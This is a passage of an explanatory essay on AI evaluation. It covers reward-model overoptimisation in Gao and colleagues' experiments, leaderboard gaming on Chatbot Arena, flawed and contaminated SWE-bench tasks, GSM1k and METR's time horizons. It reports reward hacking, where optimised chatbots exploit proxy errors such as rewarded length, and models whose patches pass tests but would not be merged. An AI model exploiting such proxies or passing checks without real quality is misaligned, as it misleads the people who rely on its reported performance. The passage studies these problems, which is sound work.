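To see why, let F be the share of the original chatbot's answers that a given answer outscores. Keeping the best of n makes that answer n × F^(n−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log F, and log F averages −1/n when the answer is the best of n. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each further unit of divergence takes nearly three times as many answers.

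Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original chatbot, Gao and colleagues found that two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
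|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |

With best-of-n, the gold score falls back to its starting value at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, this happens at about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, values invented for illustration, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per question. It returns to its starting value only at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million. A company with such a proxy could pass the peak without noticing much of a decline.

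Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000, and it also held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Independent normal errors cannot explain these results, because with such errors the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves beyond the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, and optimisation produces overlong answers. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which fits this explanation if larger models make fewer errors of this kind. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons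 barely did better than chance.

A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same divergence does not mean the same selection pressure under both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

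The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard is itself a model. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, which optimisation can also exploit. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that people would not make. The curves are therefore better evidence that the gold score rises and falls than of how much optimisation a chatbot trained on human judgements can take before it gets worse.

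### What later work adds

Later researchers have asked what determines where the peak lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of comparison data without finding a clean rule for its effect. They derive one from a simple model in which the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, no method of choosing answers can improve the average true value by more than

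σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. The best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which is where the logarithm comes from.

The formula implies that the returns from more data diminish quickly. Ignoring the constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Developers can also use the formula to decide how far to optimise, since the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

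Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't show which logarithmic form is right. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted better when the labels were exact. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at roughly 95 to 96%.

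This supports the earlier finding that gains at first grow with the square root of the KL divergence, now with newer and larger models. However, the theory explains a ceiling but not the decline beyond it. The experiments also still use a model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a company with only a proxy would not have.

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the chatbot close to the original, where the reward model is most reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail altogether if the rewards have a heavy tail. A chatbot could behave exactly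 as before almost all the time but very occasionally write something to which the reward model wrongly gives an enormous score. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high even though its divergence was close to zero and its answers were no better.

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had one model, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. The result was less clear for 30,000 strings of random text. A deliberate search for texts with extreme rewards found none that would let a chatbot gain much reward with little divergence. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed as well, though they measured only the rewards, not the errors.

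Light-tailed errors would be reassuring if they were also independent of the true value, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are independent. Gao and colleagues' results support that doubt. The gold score fell, but it should have kept rising if the errors in their proxies were light-tailed and independent. The more likely explanation is that answers with large errors, such as overlong ones, also tend to be worse.

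Maier and colleagues go much further, arguing that nobody can write down what people want as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They regard the strong regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and argue for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their claim about what can be known in advance is sound, because Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only by consulting their gold model. Treating the strong regime as a plausible default is harder to defend. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy, and measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that it was not heavy for the reward models of the time. Developers can also collect new human ratings during optimisation and stop when these begin to fall. They would then find the peak shortly after passing it, which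 is good enough for a chatbot's style but not where a single bad outcome would be irreversible. This method would also fail if the human raters made the same mistakes as the reward model.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Selection works the same way when the candidates are whole models and the judges are people. On Chatbot Arena, a public website started in 2023, anyone can type a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its ranking became one of the most closely watched in the industry.

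The operators turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength such that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the scale familiar from chess,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%. Unlike a simple win rate, the score accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. The calculation assumes that the votes are a fair sample, that models rank consistently (if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C), and that a chain of comparisons links every model to every other.

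A Chatbot Arena rating is a fairly direct measure of which answers visitors to the site prefer, but people use it as a proxy for how good a model is in general. The difference became hard to ignore in April 2025, when Maverick, one of Meta's Llama 4 models, rose to second place. Users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason may have been that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. Even if the votes were accurate for the version on the site, they were poor evidence about the model that people could use.

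### The best of many private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that providers had a subtler way to raise their ratings. They examined data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some companies could test many versions privately on the site, see the ratings and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, as they disclose.)

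Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a rating that has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the company should expect its highest rating to be about 15 points too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best rating (standard error 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
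| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The excess grows slowly as variants are added, so most of it comes from the first few. A limit of 30 variants would barely reduce it, but the limit of three that Singh and colleagues suggest would cut it to about 8 points.

Variants are rarely equal in practice, so part of the gain is usually real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will score about 34 points above the mean on average. By the formula for normal errors, 80% of that, or about 28 points, is real, and only about 7 points are excess. A company that tests varied models can therefore end up with one that visitors prefer. Selection misleads most when the variants are nearly the same, because the differences in their scores are then mostly luck.

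Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models themselves, and the copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so a difference of 17 is no surprise. Luck alone can therefore move a model several places, but two copies are too few to measure how large the effect usually is. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

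Their simulations are harder to use. The paper's summary of the results gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures are based on the highest rating among variants that differ in strength, so neither measures inflation alone.

Private testing also gives companies data they can train on, because each variant collects prompts from the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained versions of a model on mixes containing different shares of it. On ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, the share of comparisons won rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70%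 of the mix. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

This is stronger evidence than the case of the two identical copies that ratings can rise without a rise in general ability. Singh and colleagues changed only the training data, and the score on Arena-like prompts moved much more than the scores elsewhere. Collecting more votes would remove the luck from a rating but not the advantage gained from the training data. The improvement was still real for people who ask the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask.

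### The operators' reply and the rules since

The Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, they said their policy prevents companies from simply reporting their best score from testing, because the Arena publishes a score only for the model that the company releases. According to the news site The Decoder, they also disputed that entering several variants automatically gives an advantage. Critics had also charged that some companies' models appeared too often. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the site shows the best models more often, whichever company makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

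Publishing only the released model's score prevents a company from advertising one variant's rating while selling another. But Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest rating and leave the other ratings unpublished. The formula for normal errors supports him. The operators are right that testing many variants can lead to a better model, but if the company chooses by rating and the published rating includes the votes used to choose, part of that rating is luck. Readers cannot correct for that luck without knowing how many variants the company tested.

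LMArena's leaderboard policy of 8 September 2025 restricts the ranking to generally available models, and since that month the operators have recorded changes to their method in a public changelog. The restriction addresses the problem with Maverick but does not by itself correct for the number of variants tested. To do that, the operators could calculate the published rating only from votes cast after the company had chosen a variant. The rating of a variant that had merely been lucky would then fall toward its true level, while a variant that visitors really preferred would keep its place.

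## SWE-bench Verified: passing tests and solving problems

Votes on Chatbot Arena depend on the tastes of the site's visitors. Programming seems to allow a more objective measure, because a computer can run a model's code and check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, became one of the most widely quoted benchmarks of this kind.

### How a model passes

The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone who finds a bug in one can describe it in a public report called an *issue*. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, or *patch*, by opening a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the main version. The programmer usually adds tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

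In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, and grading software runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

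This procedure is easy to repeat, and a model cannot pass by sounding convincing. But the programmers wrote the tests to check their own patches, not to judge every possible fix.

### The benchmark's rise and OpenAI's audit

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 problems, 850 of them from Django, a tool for building websites. Some were impossible to solve because their tests required details that the issue did not mention. OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that had passed the review. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks AI companies love to list when they release a model.

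Scores rose quickly at first. The leading models of early 2025 solved 40 to 52% of the problems, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record later reached 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

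To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the most capable model or person.

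In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in one particular way. For instance, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the model is given a description of only one.

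### What a score above 84% would mean

About 82 of the 138 audited problems (59.4%) were flawed, or 16% of the full set. That rate is a poor guide to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones o3 struggled with. If nobody could pass the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model with the record score of 80.9% could have solved about 97% of those 418, which would help to explain why progress had slowed.

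A model that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 of the flawed problems. This would not prove that it had seen the answers, because a flawed test can still accept some correct patches. A model might choose the expected function name by luck, or infer it from the names of similar functions in the project. OpenAI's selection rule also allowed for occasional success, since it included problems that o3 solved in some attempts but not others.

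Still, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage on these problems. Suppose a skilled model without that memory finds the right name one time in ten, while a model that remembers the fix produces the name nine times in ten. The model that remembers is then nine times as likely to pass. A higher score on these problems is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer tasks drawn from project histories in a similar way. In July 2026 it retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged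 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

By these figures, a model can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 if only 200 are broken. Some broken tasks are easier because their tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in about 69 tasks, and the agents' review did so in about 30. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'. It may have guessed well or remembered the fixes, but we can't tell which from the score.

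### How to detect contamination

SWE-bench problems are especially prone to contamination because the projects are public and many companies train on their code. A developer with access to the training data can search it for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It compared only the problem statements, not the reference answers. A similar search for SWE-bench problems could miss a copy of the project's code that contains the fix but not the issue.

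People without access to a model's training data have to prompt the model to find out what it has memorized. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to draw this out of three other models. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a description and a fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact condition that a Django fix had added, but placed it a few lines too early.

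OpenAI's published example for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, but the original fix had deleted that comment. The quotation shows that Claude had seen the older code, which any model taking the test receives.

The method also has the weakness that Pfungst found in the tests of Clever Hans, which is that the questioner knew the answer. GPT-5 had the original fix and could have revealed it in its hints. For the cases it counted as strong, OpenAI had another model check for such leaks. Arbitrary details are also useful evidence that a model had seen the fix before, because a good programmer might work out a one-line fix from the issue but would be unlikely to guess its line numbers.

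When a model solves a problem that it should rarely be able to solve by skill alone, that is more direct evidence that memory affects its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning before answering, the model wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

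OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it and no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world programming. The evidence supports the view that memory helps on some problems, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points it adds overall. To estimate that, researchers would need comparable problems that the models could not have seen.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin

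Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built such a set for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems. They hired people to write new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to match the number of steps in the solution. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 of 2,108 problems became GSM1k.

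The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When annotators tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models that could not have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

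Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, dropped at almost every size, but the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Even the models with large drops could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

To see whether memorisation explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how familiar each model found the text of GSM8K. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text given what came before, so they calculated

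familiarity = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where c is the number of characters and the xᵢ are the successive pieces of text. Models that found GSM8K more familiar tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But there were clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops found the text relatively unfamiliar. The Llemma models found it very familiar, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly fell.

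Having test questions in the training data therefore does not always inflate a score, and other practices can inflate one too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or picked whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K. Their results also weaken the inference from OpenAI's questioning, because a model that can recite a fix may be able to solve the problem without relying on memory, as the leading models of 2024 probably could with school arithmetic.

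### Training for the kind of task

A twin benchmark can't show whether a developer trained a model on thousands of problems of the same general kind, because scores on the old and new versions should both rise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task", a term that includes any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. They do not consider it malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

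Comparisons between models can mislead when the models have had different amounts of such practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they gave the models the same practice on relevant data before testing them, so the higher scores alone don't show that training methods have improved. Many apparent cases of *emergence*, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, largely vanished too.

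Whether such practice makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used for. A company that wants a model to fix bugs in Python projects benefits if the developer trained it to do that. But the score is weaker evidence that the model is better at programming in general, or that its developer has found a better way to train models.

### Patches that pass but would not be merged

A model that hasn't memorized the answer can also pass the tests with a patch that a project would reject. METR first looked at this in its *Research Update* (August 2025). It had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge.

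Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, however. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, all four would be rejected one time in 16. The reasons for rejection are more informative than the number of rejections. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch.

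METR repeated the exercise in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified itself and with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 issues, along with 47 of the original human patches. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years before.

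METR used that 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests. Even after the correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The only problem with some was poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

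METR does not take this as proof of a lasting limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The results are therefore strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model's first attempt would resolve 60% of real issues, but they give little evidence of how much a model could do with a reviewer's help. METR also found signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference became small and uncertain when METR included only the leading model at each date.

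METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 issues. This does not contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a correct patch, because a patch that fails a flawed test may itself be wrong. METR's 27 issues were also not a random sample, and OpenAI had deliberately looked at hard problems.

### The case for rankings

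Flawed scores may still rank models correctly. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. Researchers had been tuning their models on the same test images for years. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period, and had workers label them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

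They separated three possible causes of the fall. Let S be the old test set, S′ the new one, D and D′ the wider collections of images that they represent, and L a model's error rate. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L(S) − L(D) is the effect of tuning models to the old test images, and L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of any difference in difficulty between the collections. L(D′) − L(S′) is sampling error, which for 10,000 images is only about one point either way. If tuning were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had learned from more rounds of testing. Instead, the results closely followed the line

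new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so models with old scores of 70% and 80% would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new images. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 11. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images.

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the work on training for the test task, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he regards them as fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The leading example is ImageNet, where AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat all its rivals in 2012. The result persuaded much of the field to change direction. To make that decision, researchers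 needed to know that AlexNet was much better than the alternatives, not its exact accuracy. In the replication, AlexNet still beat a version of the older approach by about 20 points, compared with 21 on the original images.

The argument is convincing for ImageNet, where researchers generally trained their models on the same set of images. But companies that make language models choose their own training data, so one model may have had far more practice on the test task than another. On GSM1k, scores fell for some families of models and not for others, which can change their order. METR's merge study gives another reason for doubt. It converted the results into a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

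| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last, probably because the maintainers objected to the quality of its code more often. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact order in the right-hand column deserves little weight. But by both standards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first and does much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

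Rankings are therefore most reliable when the score differences are large or the models have had similar training, as when a developer compares two versions of its own model. They are much less reliable for rival models a few points apart near the top of the scale. Some decisions also depend on a model's absolute level of ability. For example, OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A ranking does not show whether any of the models is capable enough to be dangerous.

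## METR's time horizon and the work it is taken to predict

A benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the questions. METR's time horizon is meant to measure models on a scale that people can understand without knowing the test. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR published its first chart of time horizons in March 2025, and the chart has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to build support for slowing AI development. People who use the chart to argue for a slowdown treat the horizon as a sign of how much real work AI systems can do, or soon will.

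### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's method, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with complete instructions and a program that marks the result. The easiest take a person a few seconds, and the hardest in the suite METR used for most of 2026 took about 30 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). One task, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

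METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.

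METR then has each model attempt every task several times in a *harness*, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

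To turn a model's results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more able model has a higher α. Each doubling of t raises log₂ t by one, which lowers the log odds by β. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂ t = α/β.

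The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's predicted success rate on two-hour tasks is 50% overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the task suite METR used at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. A company that learns which tasks a model can do may therefore get much more reliable work from it than the 50% rate suggests.

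### From 50% to 80%

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same curve. At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. To raise the log odds from zero to 1.386, the task has to become shorter by 1.386/β doublings:

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386/β)

In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, a difference of 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.386, the log-odds of 80%, by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.405. With a β of 1, the same 50% horizon would have given an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes.

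A β of 0.405 means that the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. On this curve, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 40% of tasks twice as long. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives very short horizons:

| Success rate | Odds of success | Task length on Claude Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 h 49 min |
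| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 7 min |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2 min |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 seconds |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases one objection on this in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Marcus considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and he argues that a chart based on only 50% success does not address it at all.

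METR says it can't measure time horizons at higher success rates well. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If the marking program wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in fifty, even a perfect model scores only 98%. The seven seconds in the table should therefore not be read as a measurement. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That expectation concerns how fast models are improving and doesn't address Marcus's complaint about how reliable they are now.

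### The trend and the update of November 2026

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The record horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end of that period.

The estimated rate of progress depends partly on the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

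The suite was also running out of tasks that the best models could not do. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and from May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

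Harder tasks are expensive to add. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest horizons at about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Faisal attributes both figures to the news site The Information,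 so they are less reliable than figures taken directly from METR.

If these estimates are right, progress was faster than at least one informed forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her January forecast that the record time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, had decided that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She also warned against taking the estimates for the newest models literally, because people had guessed the human times for many of the long tasks.

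The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts about AI systems that improve AI, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write the code for them.

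Training may explain part of the difference. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code runs or its proof is correct, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder. Most tasks used to measure the time horizon can be scored automatically, so the horizon is likely to grow faster than skill at work that a program cannot score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task had a similar effect on other benchmarks.

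### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

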